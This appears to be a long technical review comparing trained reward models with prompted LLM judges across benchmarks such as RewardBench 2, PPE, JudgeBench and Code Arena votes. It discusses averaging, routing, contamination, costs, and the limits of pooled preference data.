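The starting model seems to matter more than the number of examples. On RM-Bench, training on J1's 22,000 pairs added 13 points to the score of a model that had not learned to reason at length. FARE's 2.5 million examples added less than one point to the score of gpt-oss-20B, which had already learned to do so. The ordinary release of Qwen3-8B, without special training as a judge, also scored slightly higher than FARE's 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE correctness (64.8%) and RM-Bench (79.9%). FARE's judge did much better on tool use and on finding errors in mathematical steps, which general training may cover less well.

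General training in reasoning can produce part of the same improvement. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning examples from its R1 model that were not focused on judging. This raised the model's PPE correctness score to 71.1%, three-quarters of the gain that took J1 to 72.9%. But its JudgeBench score fell to 46.0%, so training as a judge still helped with subtle errors. All the starting models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models score higher before any judge training, so that training probably adds less on questions with a checkable answer.

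Training has done less to improve agreement with human votes. J1 improved the 70-billion-parameter model by only 0.4 points on them, perhaps because its training pairs contained no human votes. FLAMe was trained on millions of human judgments, but its accuracy on preferences between poems was 54.2% before training and 53.6% after (on a sample of at most 256 pairs). Reasoning may also not be the best way to learn what voters like. When the DeepSeek researchers trained a scalar reward model on compatible data, starting from the same Gemma model, it matched 68.3% of human votes in PPE, against 64.7% for DeepSeek-GRM. The scalar model was much worse on RMB (57.9% against 69.0%), so neither kind of judge was better on both benchmarks.

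A trained judge can also lose its advantage when developers use it to train another model. In story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of the same 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judges gave only verdicts, training the judge helped throughout, and the best story-writing model reached a rating of 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one. When the judges reasoned first, the story-writing model trained with the trained judge led early and peaked at 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the model trained with the untrained judge.

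## Trained and prompted judges on public benchmarks

The strongest trained judge in published comparisons is Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model from July 2025. It beats prompted models from 2024 by a wide margin. Its lead is much smaller against newer models or against several models voting together, and the lead mostly disappears on questions with a checkable answer.

The table shows judging accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the comparison has no score. Most of the scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

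| Judge and date | Type | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Prompted | 67.7 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 59.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | Prompted | – | – | – | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | Prompted | – | – | 77.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Prompted | – | – | 76.5 | – |
| Skywork's labelling models, combined (2024–2025) | Prompted | 75.7 | 89.6 | 83.2 | 87.8 |
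| INF-ORM 70B (2024) | Trained | 64.2 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B (July 2025) | Trained | 70.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2025) | Trained | 77.3 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Same, plus pairs with reversed labels | Trained | 79.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 83.4 |

The best Skywork model scores 12 points higher than GPT-4o on human votes, but only 4 points higher than the combined labelling models. The combined models score higher than the Skywork model on both tests of correctness, where a strong general model can often work out the answer itself.

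Trained judges did not always do better on taste, either. INF-ORM, the best open reward model before Skywork's, matched human votes less often than GPT-4o did. The case for trained judges on these benchmarks therefore depends heavily on models trained on one dataset.

The overall JudgeBench scores make the gap between Skywork's model and o3-mini look larger than it is, because they give the four subjects equal weight even though the benchmark has 154 knowledge pairs and only 42 coding pairs. If every pair counts equally, Skywork's model gets 286 of the 350 right (81.7%) and o3-mini gets 283 (80.9%). Skywork's model scores higher on knowledge questions (79.9% to 67.5%) and slightly higher in mathematics, while o3-mini scores higher on reasoning (89.8% to 78.6%) and coding (100% to 85.7%).

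GPT-4o scores 57% when counted that way, the same as in Tan and colleagues' own tests. The prompted scores therefore probably follow Tan and colleagues' rule, which counts contradictory verdicts as errors and slightly favours scalar reward models.

### How much better prompting can do

Prompted judges can improve without training when they use more reasoning effort. On JudgeBench, o3-mini scores 74.8% at low reasoning effort, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. A comparison that names the model but not its reasoning effort can therefore be off by more than ten points.

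Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried some cheap ways to improve a judge on RewardBench 2. Two worked best. One was to have the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 eight times and average the scores. The other was to add a sentence to the prompt about what matters in that category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics or obeying every formatting instruction. They wrote these sentences before collecting any results.

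Their best score was 85.8%, which they report as 13.5 points above the baseline, but the two scores come from different models. The 72.3% baseline is a single mark from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), and the 85.8% is from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) with both techniques. With the same model, the gain is still large, at 11.1 points for Sonnet and 11.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (2026).

Most of the gain came from averaging. For GPT-5.4, averaging alone added 9.8 points and criteria alone added 3.0. Criteria could also lower accuracy. When Sonnet's scores were already averaged over eight samples, adding the mathematics criterion cut its accuracy in that category from 89.0% to 75.3%.

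Averaging several marks helps partly because it breaks ties. Lail and Markham count a tie for the highest mark as an error, and GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of items with one mark but on only 4.5% with eight. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a 9 on 60% of tries and a wrong answer a 9 on 40% of tries, and otherwise gives an 8. With one mark each, the right answer wins 36% of the time, the wrong one wins 16%, and they tie 48% of the time. With eight marks each, the right answer has the higher average 72% of the time, the wrong one does 14% of the time, and they tie 14% of the time.

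Measured accuracy doubles in this example, though the judge prefers the wrong answer almost as often as before. If a coin toss settled the ties, accuracy would rise from 60% to 79%, so about half of the measured gain comes from the rule for scoring ties. This rule barely affects scalar reward models, because they hardly ever give two answers exactly the same score.

Haiku's 85.8% is also not directly comparable with the 86.5% for Skywork's model. Lail and Markham left out the "Ties" category, which has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. They counted every item equally, while the official score is the average of six category scores. The next table compares the judges on the five categories they share. For the Skywork models, the last column is calculated from the category scores and the number of items in each category.

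| Judge | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one mark | 76.4 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 34.0 | 87.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4, eight marks and criteria | 89.1 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 48.8 | 93.2 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight marks and criteria | 86.1 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 68.1 | 94.0 | 85.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.8 | 96.4 | 77.0 | 49.1 | 94.0 | 85.0 |
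| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 87.9 | 99.2 | 83.1 | 67.8 | 97.3 | 91.1 |

Skywork's best model scores about five points higher than Haiku, and nearly all of that lead comes from the Focus category, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the question. Without Focus, Skywork's model scores 88.0% and Haiku 87.1%.

Prompted judges may do poorly on Focus partly because they rate each answer without seeing the others. Malik and colleagues tried having judges rate answers separately and showing them all four at once, and reported the better result for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scored 92.1% on Focus in their tests.

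Haiku's criteria depended on knowing each question's category, which gave it an advantage over the reward models. But Lail and Markham put it at a disadvantage by turning reasoning off. Reasoning might have raised its score further, though it might also have replaced some of the benefit of averaging.

### Judging images

Prompted judges have a clearer lead on images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks: making images from text, editing images, writing text with images in it, and reasoning with images. It includes only pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2025) chose the preferred answer on 75–80% of pairs, depending on the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66–75%, and GPT-4o, which researchers still often use as a judge, scored 59%. People scored above 90%.

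Models trained on human preferences score lower on the text-to-image task than prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) and GPT-5, at least in the results compiled by the benchmark website Wizwand. One Wizwand list shows 75.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5, compared with 66% for UnifiedReward-Thinking, 60.2% for HPSv3 and 58.6% for PickScore. UnifiedReward-Flex has the highest score of any trained model, 69.2%, in a second list, *Image Generation Assessment on MMRB2 (test)*. These figures are second-hand, and the two lists differ by a point or two on some models.

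Preference data may still be useful for judging images despite this comparison. Several of the trained models beat a prompted Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 57.6%. Some of the trained models date from 2023, and no one seems to have applied anything like Skywork's curation to images on the same scale. But for now, anyone choosing an image judge by its accuracy on this benchmark should probably prompt a recent general model.

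### Missing scores for the newest models

Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading general models of late 2026 on PPE, RewardBench 2 or JudgeBench. New papers on trained judges often compare them with much older models. For example, *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a method for training generative reward models with 7 billion parameters. The only prompted judges in its main comparison are the two models from which its reward models were trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025).

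Training improved both models considerably. The one built on DeepSeek's model rose from 57.9% to 79.2% on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions and from 32.7% to 70.2% on safety. But in Lail and Markham's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.6% and 94.0% in the same categories. The procedures differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but comparing the trained models only with the 7-billion-parameter baselines would give far too favourable an impression of training.

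Studies of other kinds of judging do include recent models. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well 27 prompted judges could tell whether a software agent had completed a task on a computer, and Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) was the most accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested how well ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could tell whether answers to very hard exam questions were right. The ten models averaged 96.5%.

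That figure can't substitute for a result on a preference benchmark, because the judges were given the correct answer and only had to check whether two answers matched. The judges also helped set the standard they were scored against. When at least 90% of the 60 judge setups agreed on an item, as they did for 553 of the 600 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth.

Even so, the study shows that two accurate judges can behave very differently. The share of a judge's errors that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. An overall accuracy score doesn't capture this difference, which matters if the judge's verdicts later serve as a training reward.

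### Overlap between training data and tests

A trained judge can score well because its training data contained the test questions. This is a particular worry with benchmarks that reuse public material. For example, PPE's correctness half and JudgeBench both draw on MMLU-Pro, a public knowledge test. Skywork's search for shared text found no real contamination, but it could have missed reworded questions.

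Skywork's small model beats o3-mini by 12 points on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, which looks odd because judging ability usually tracks problem-solving ability. The small model may have learned facts from the much stronger models that labelled its data, or learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes when it is wrong. Undetected overlap between its training data and the benchmark could also explain the result. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

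Skywork's results on RewardBench 2 are less likely to reflect familiarity with the test. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and it came out in June 2025, after Skywork had run its early experiments on the other six benchmarks. Skywork's best model still beats INF-ORM on it by 10 points. The lead is larger on two older tests, at 15.6 points on PPE's human votes and 20.6 on RM-Bench, so some of the advantage there may come from familiarity. However, points on RewardBench 2's four-way choices aren't equivalent to points on pairs.

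Skywork's team also compared judges with human choices on a private set of pairs. The Llama-based reward model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaked benchmark questions can't explain its 7-point lead over GPT-4o. But if the private labels came from the same annotators and guidelines as the training labels, the reward model had an advantage.

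Prompted judges may also have been trained on the test examples. Their developers rarely disclose the training data, so outsiders can't run even the imperfect search that Skywork's researchers ran.

A benchmark can also stop being informative even without leakage. Of the 20 best reward models on the original RewardBench, 16 use the same base model or very similar training data. Skywork's researchers found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results on newer benchmarks.

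### Why the Llama model beats the Qwen model

The choice of base model affects the comparison with prompted judges as much as the data does. Trained on the same Skywork pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scores 6.5 points higher on average than Qwen3 8B. On RewardBench 2, the trained Qwen model beats Gemini 2.5 Flash by only one point.

Skywork's researchers don't explain the gap, but Llama has no advantage at the smaller sizes, where the 3-billion-parameter Llama version averages 77.1% and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version 77.8%. The gap appears at 8 billion parameters, where Llama gains almost 9 points over its smaller version and Qwen3 gains only 1.5. Gemma 2 9B reaches 82.8% with the curated data and Qwen2.5 7B reaches 75.4%, so the Qwen models may be the unusual ones.

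The difference is largest when style is misleading. On the hard setting of RM-Bench, the Llama version scores 86.5% and the Qwen3 version 70.1%. In mathematics on RewardBench 2, they score almost the same, 77.6% and 77.0%.

One possible reason is what the base models learned before they were trained on preference pairs. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the same data. Those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were strong overall, but a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B did best in mathematics, beating even reward models with 70 billion parameters. The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different later training, and skills from that training seemed to carry over to the reward model.

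The curation process could also favour Llama. If the reward models that filtered the pairs were built on Llama, the pairs they kept may suit another Llama model better. The result could also come from random variation between training runs. Repeating the training with several random seeds, and with filters built on Qwen3, would help test both explanations.

### From benchmark scores to better answers

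Benchmark accuracy seems to be a good guide to best-of-N results. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the two on RewardBench 2. Factuality was the most predictive category, and the mathematics category predicted results in both mathematics and coding. Focus was less predictive, which matters because it accounts for almost all of Skywork's lead over Haiku. The reward models in the experiment varied widely in quality, so the correlation among the few best could be weaker. Hu and colleagues also found a strong correlation between accuracy on their image benchmark and best-of-N results.

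The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict from a reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. Its average on nine tests was 54.1 before this training, and reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 raised it to roughly 60.

Results depended more on the match between the reward model and the model being trained than on the reward model's benchmark score. They dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different base model, even for some of the top scorers on the benchmark, and also dropped when it had learned from different kinds of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

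Skywork's experiments complicate this advice. The table shows the average score of two language models on four tests after training with different reward models. The first row gives their scores before this training, when both had already learned from example answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmark scores | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen2.5 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
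| None | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B (2025) | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

In both columns, reward models with higher average scores produced better language models. RewardBench scores alone did not reliably predict the results. One reward model scored 93.1% on it but made the Llama model worse, while another with almost the same score improved the Llama model by 5 points. The Llama-based reward model also trained the Qwen model best, so a reward model and the language model it trains don't always need a shared origin. But four reward models are a small sample, and other language models graded the trained models' answers, so the results partly measure which answers prompted judges rate highly.

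The most direct evidence on prompted judges comes from software agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes training agents to carry out tasks on an Android phone, with a judge deciding after each attempt whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-5-mini judged 92.2% of attempts correctly, and the agent trained with it completed 45.4% of the easy tasks. GPT-5.2 and a Qwen model each judged 88.8% of attempts correctly, and the agents trained with them completed 42.6% and 39.9% of the easy tasks, respectively.

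The difference between the last two may come from the kind of mistake each judge made. When GPT-5.2 judged an attempt successful, it was right 93.7% of the time, against 80.2% for the Qwen model, so the Qwen model more often rewarded failures. The researchers call the difference suggestive, because the two agents' final versions, unlike their best ones, tied on the full set of tasks.

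## When training data come from the task being judged

The benchmarks in the previous section cover many subjects, and most of the trained judges had learned from other data. Training should help most when the data are in-domain, meaning the preference pairs come from the same task and source as the outputs to be judged. It usually does help, but in a large test from October 2026 training gave a lead of less than two points over a prompted judge, and some trained judges do badly when the task changes.

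### Votes on websites

Code Arena works like Chatbot Arena, except that the two models each build a website, and the user tries both sites before voting. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* used these votes to compare trained and prompted judges. The researchers took votes from July 2026, trained a scalar reward model based on Qwen3.5-9B (2026) on 20,160 of them, and tested it on 6,858 later ones. They left out ties, sites that failed to build, and votes cast after less than a minute or more than ten minutes on the sites.

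Source code alone may not show that a game freezes or that a menu looks ugly, so the researchers had a software agent use each site for up to 30 steps, clicking and typing as a visitor would, and gave the judges a recording. The prompted judges were Google's Gemini 3 Flash (2025) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna (2026), chosen partly for their low cost. Each judged every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average across the two orders.

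The table shows judging accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the paper's text gives no figure. The reward model's scores are averages over five training runs.

| Evidence | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Reward model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 65.6 | 69.7 |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6 | – |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| Recording without code | – | 69.0 |

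GPT 5.6 Luna did well from code alone, and further evidence made no significant difference to it. The best prompted result was Gemini's 69.1%.

The paper's introduction gives different scores for the reward model, 68.2% with code and 70.2% with recordings. These scores probably come from versions given only each site's main file, since the table's 69.7% is for the full source code, but the appendices don't confirm this.

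The lead over Gemini is small on either figure. A lead of 1.7 points is about 117 of the 6,858 pairs, and 1.1 points is about 75. Because both judges saw the same pairs, the standard error of the lead depends on how often exactly one judge is right. If that happens on 20% of pairs, the standard error is √(0.2 / 6,858), or 0.54 points. If both judges are about 70% accurate and their errors are unrelated, it happens on about 42% of pairs, and the standard error is 0.78 points. A lead of 1.7 points is therefore two to three standard errors and probably real, while 1.1 points could more easily be chance. Differences between training runs add a little more uncertainty.

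Adding a screenshot and a recording to the code raised Gemini's accuracy by 3.5 points, about as much as the reward model's 4.1-point lead over Gemini when both saw only code. The same additions raised the reward model's accuracy by one or two points. Its lead on code alone suggests that the votes may have taught it which kinds of code tend to produce sites that people like. But that lead doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two judges are built on different models and the researchers did not test Qwen3.5-9B as a prompted judge.

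A stronger prompted judge might also close the gap. On the related task of identifying broken features in games, GPT 5.6 Luna was 65.2% accurate, while GPT 5.6 Sol, a more capable model from the same family, was 71.1% accurate.

All the training votes predate the test votes, so the reward model can't have trained on the test sites, and it had to judge newer and more advanced work than it had learned from. It still did at least as well as Gemini. However, the voting procedure and the kinds of site stayed the same. The researchers also don't compare the reward model's accuracy on older and newer sites, so we can't tell how quickly it goes out of date.

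Perhaps no judge can score far above 70% on votes like these. When two experts rejudged 100 pairs of websites for *WebDevJudge* (2025), they at first agreed little with each other or with the original votes. Agreement reached 89.7% only after the annotators had detailed rubrics.

### Larger leads in other tasks

Trained reward models have shown a clearer advantage in judging stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. A scalar and a generative reward model each matched the human labels on 78% of 2,480 test pairs. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), matched them on 73%. The difference is too large to be sampling error, although newer prompted judges might do better.

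Arena, the company that runs both voting sites, reports in a blog post that its own text reward model, trained on millions of votes, predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 (all 2025). The post doesn't give the underlying accuracies.

Arena uses the reward model to rank new language models before enough people have voted on them. A version trained on votes through April 2026 ranked models released after that date almost exactly as later votes did, with a correlation above 0.98. A judge can be wrong on many pairs and still rank models well, because random errors average out over thousands of comparisons.

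### Learning local conventions

Part of the advantage probably comes from conventions that differ between groups of labellers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found conflicting preferences across seven feedback datasets. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), for example, Chatbot Arena's voters don't appear to favour politeness or ethical remarks, while the annotators of two other datasets do. A prompted judge with a general instruction to pick the better answer has to guess which convention applies, whereas a reward model can learn it from the labels.

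Suppose that quality decides 60% of pairs, and that any competent judge gets 80% of these right. A convention decides the rest. A prompted judge that doesn't know the convention gets half of the pairs it decides right, so its overall accuracy is 68%. A reward model that has learned the convention might get 70% of those pairs right, which raises overall accuracy to 76%. If the reward model then has to judge for people with the opposite convention, it gets only 30% of those pairs right, and its overall accuracy drops to 60%, below the prompted judge's 68%.

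Some conventions can be put into words instead. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of replies from an online shop's chatbot. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers measured agreement with these ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. With a short rubric, Qwen3.5-9B scored −0.40 on toxicity. With the full guideline the human raters had used, it scored 0.76 without any training.

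Training still did better than the guideline. The researchers left the judge's weights unchanged and used 9,615 rated replies to train only 32 vectors placed in front of the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B then matched the ratings more closely than prompted GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra (both 2026) on all three qualities. However, the GPT models had only the short rubric, so the full guideline might have narrowed or closed the gap.

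Training the vectors partly taught the models how to use the scale. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had partly read the toxicity scale backwards, and reversing its ratings raised its agreement from −0.54 to 0.39. But the trained vectors also improved every model on ToxiGen, a dataset of short texts unrelated to shopping, where Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.62.

### The 2024 study of fine-tuned judges

The best-known warning about trained judges comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* by Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024). They tested four judges from 2023, built on Llama models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, against the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Each trained judge came with its own test set, made in much the same way as its training data. The researchers also tested the judges on one another's test sets and on tasks that none had been trained for.

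The table compares each judge with GPT-4 on the judge's own test, on multi-turn conversations (MT-Bench), and on pairs in which the worse answer looks more polished (the four adversarial sets of LLMBar). Scores are percentages, except on Prometheus's own test, where they are correlations with the reference marks.

| Judge | Own test (GPT-4's score) | MT-Bench | LLMBar, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
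| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 (84.2) | 48.7 | 23.1–46.8 |
| PandaLM 7B | 69.0 (75.8) | 55.2 | 16.5–42.6 |
| Auto-J 13B | 53.6 (56.9) | 51.7 | 20.9–46.8 |
| Prometheus 13B (7B on LLMBar) | 0.86 (0.74) | 53.2 | 17.4–32.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | – | 66.9 | 64.2–76.6 |

The abstract says the trained judges did well on their own tests, "even surpassing GPT-4", but only Prometheus clearly surpassed it. Its reference scores also came from GPT-4, presumably an earlier version. Prometheus had learned how that version gave scores under one scheme, while the newer GPT-4 had to infer this from the prompt.

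The trained judges fell well behind on tests other than their own. They did worse than guessing on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so they must have been favouring the more polished answer. Changing the format also lowered accuracy. Prometheus had learned to mark one answer at a time, and when it had to choose between two, it was right on 25% of JudgeLM's test. Marking each answer separately and comparing the marks raised this to 54%.

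The judges had also largely stopped following instructions. Asking Auto-J specifically about factual errors made almost no difference to its scores, and JudgeLM kept to its usual output format when told to explain its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. As support, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can't write text, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, about one point below JudgeLM.

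### Whether the problem persists

Newer trained judges cope better with change but still lose accuracy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to tell right from wrong solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained some on solutions by older, weaker language models and others on solutions by newer, stronger ones. The table shows the results for a judge built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model (January 2025). An answer counted as correct only if the judge was right with the solutions shown in both orders.

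| Training | Older models' solutions | Newer models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| On older solutions | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| On newer solutions | 66.3 | 69.7 |

Retraining the judge on newer solutions raised its accuracy on those solutions by 4.4 points. The outdated judge was still 27 points more accurate than the same model without training, so it had lost only a small part of the gain from training. Training the old judge further on newer solutions raised its accuracy to only 66.1%, so starting again worked better in this case.

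New questions lowered the judge's accuracy more than new answers did. All the scores above are for problems the judge hadn't seen in training. On fresh solutions to problems it had seen, the judge trained on newer solutions scored 79.1%, more than nine points higher than on unseen problems. A team that uses a fixed set of test questions can therefore gain a lot by training on them, but the accuracy it measures on those questions won't carry over to others. Newer answers reduced accuracy less on questions from MMLU-Pro, which rely more on knowledge.

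Results on public benchmarks are mixed. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised judges, including two with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models such as Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) on four benchmarks. But in *Beyond Correctness*, the best of 14 prompted judges, Doubao-1.5-Pro (2025), was right on 68.7% of pairs of creative writing in English, while the best generative reward model was right on 81.8%. The reward model, a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, had been trained on general preference data, so its advantage didn't depend on training on pairs from the same task.

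The website reward models were sensitive to how the recordings were made. One of them, trained on recordings without code, scored 70.1% when an agent had chosen each action after looking at the screen and 67.3% when the recordings came from random clicking. In a separate study on games, using recordings made by a weaker agent lowered the score by about three points. Both losses are larger than the reward model's lead over Gemini, so a team that wants to spend less on recordings should retrain the judge on the cheaper ones.

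Gaps in the training data also matter when a reward model is used to train another model. The researchers had removed every site that failed to build, so the reward models had never learned that a broken site is bad. When the researchers used them to train a website-building model, they had to add fixed penalties for failures. Even with the same penalties, 18.7% of sites failed to build after training with a reward model given only code, compared with 11.5% after training with one given only recordings.

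### Costs and routing

Arena gets its votes free from its users, but most teams would have to pay for theirs. People in the website test spent an average of 230 seconds on each pair before voting. At that pace, 20,160 votes would take about 1,290 hours and cost roughly $26,000 at $20 an hour. Text is cheaper to label. At Skywork's estimate of 10 to 70 cents a label, 20,000 text pairs would cost $2,000 to $14,000.

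A prompted judge needs no labels, and Feng and colleagues estimate that $2,000 would pay for more than five million comparisons by a cheap one. Saving money is therefore rarely a good reason to train a reward model instead of using a cheap prompted judge. Training makes more sense when the alternative is a large reasoning model or a judge that needs expensive evidence. On websites, the reward model that saw only code was about as accurate (69.7%) as Gemini with recordings (69.1%), and it didn't need an agent to use each site first.

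A team can also combine the two kinds of judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used 6,766 pairs to train a small reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that compares two answers directly. They sent only the pairs where its prediction was uncertain to a prompted DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The reward model was right on 79% of held-out pairs from its own dataset but on only 68% of RM-Bench, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 88%.

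The routing rule tries to separate two reasons for being unsure. People may be evenly split on a pair, in which case a stronger judge can't help much. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case it might. The rule measures only unfamiliarity. It describes each pair by a list of features, φ, and calculates

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a constant and the matrix Σ shrinks in the directions that the training pairs cover well. If there were only one feature, equal to 1 for every pair of a certain kind, and the constants were all 1, then n evenly balanced training pairs of that kind would give u = √(1 + 1/(1 + n/4)). With no such pairs, u is 1.41. With four it is 1.22, and with 36 it is 1.05. A threshold of 1.3 would send only the completely unfamiliar kind to the prompted judge.

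The next table shows accuracy in per cent as the threshold falls and more pairs go to DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, the researchers also sent it the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Unfamiliar pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
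| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the possible improvement on RewardBench, and sending 44.1% achieved 69% on RM-Bench. Running time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of calls because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the unfamiliar pairs. Judging RM-Bench took 518 seconds with the reward model alone, 3,007 seconds with 44.1% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, and 5,642 seconds with all of them sent.

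Routing had a modest effect when the combined judge was used to train a language model. Sending 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the trained model's win rate on Arena Hard from 28.1% to 29.8%, while sending a similar share chosen at random raised it to 28.5%.

Huang and colleagues had tried a similar approach in 2024, sending GPT-4 the half of the pairs on which JudgeLM was least confident. This raised the average score over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 scored alone, with half as many GPT-4 calls.

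In both studies the prompted judge was more accurate overall than the trained one. But where the labels are votes from a particular group of users, the trained judge may be more accurate, and a prompted judge may do no better on pairs unfamiliar to the trained judge. Xu and colleagues also suggest using the same rule to send those pairs to human annotators and adding their labels to the training data. That would spend the labelling budget on the kinds of output that the reward model hasn't yet learned to judge.

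## Why pooled data cannot settle individual preferences

Pooled data consists of preference pairs from many people, with no record of who gave which label. More of it helps a reward model learn which answer most people prefer. But when people want different things, a reward model without information about who is asking will be wrong about some of them, however much pooled data it is trained on. The same limit applies to prompted language models without that information.

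### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a share q of users prefers answer A and the rest prefer answer B. A judge that doesn't know the user can only choose A with some probability c that is the same for everyone. It is then right with probability

cq + (1 − c)(1 − q).

This is a straight line in c, so it is highest at one end, where the judge always chooses A or always chooses B. Judging accuracy on the pair is therefore at most max(q, 1 − q). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game in which the player picks an answer before learning which user will judge it. If 51% of users prefer one answer, always picking it disappoints the other 49% every time. Picking each answer in proportion to its popularity instead disappoints every user about half the time.

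The ceiling for a whole test is the average of the ceilings for its pairs. If users are unanimous on half the pairs and split 60/40 on the rest, the ceiling is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. A judge with full information about each user's taste could score 100%. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, an ordinary reward model became less accurate as the users' tastes diverged. A ceiling like this may also partly explain why WorldPM's subjective curves stayed flat.

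More data improves the estimate of q, the share of users who prefer A. With m independent labels on a pair, the variance of the estimated share is q(1 − q)/m, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows. If q is 0.6, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with 10 labels and 1.5 points with 1,000. The extra labels can make it much more certain that A is the majority choice, but a judge that picks A is still wrong for 40% of users.

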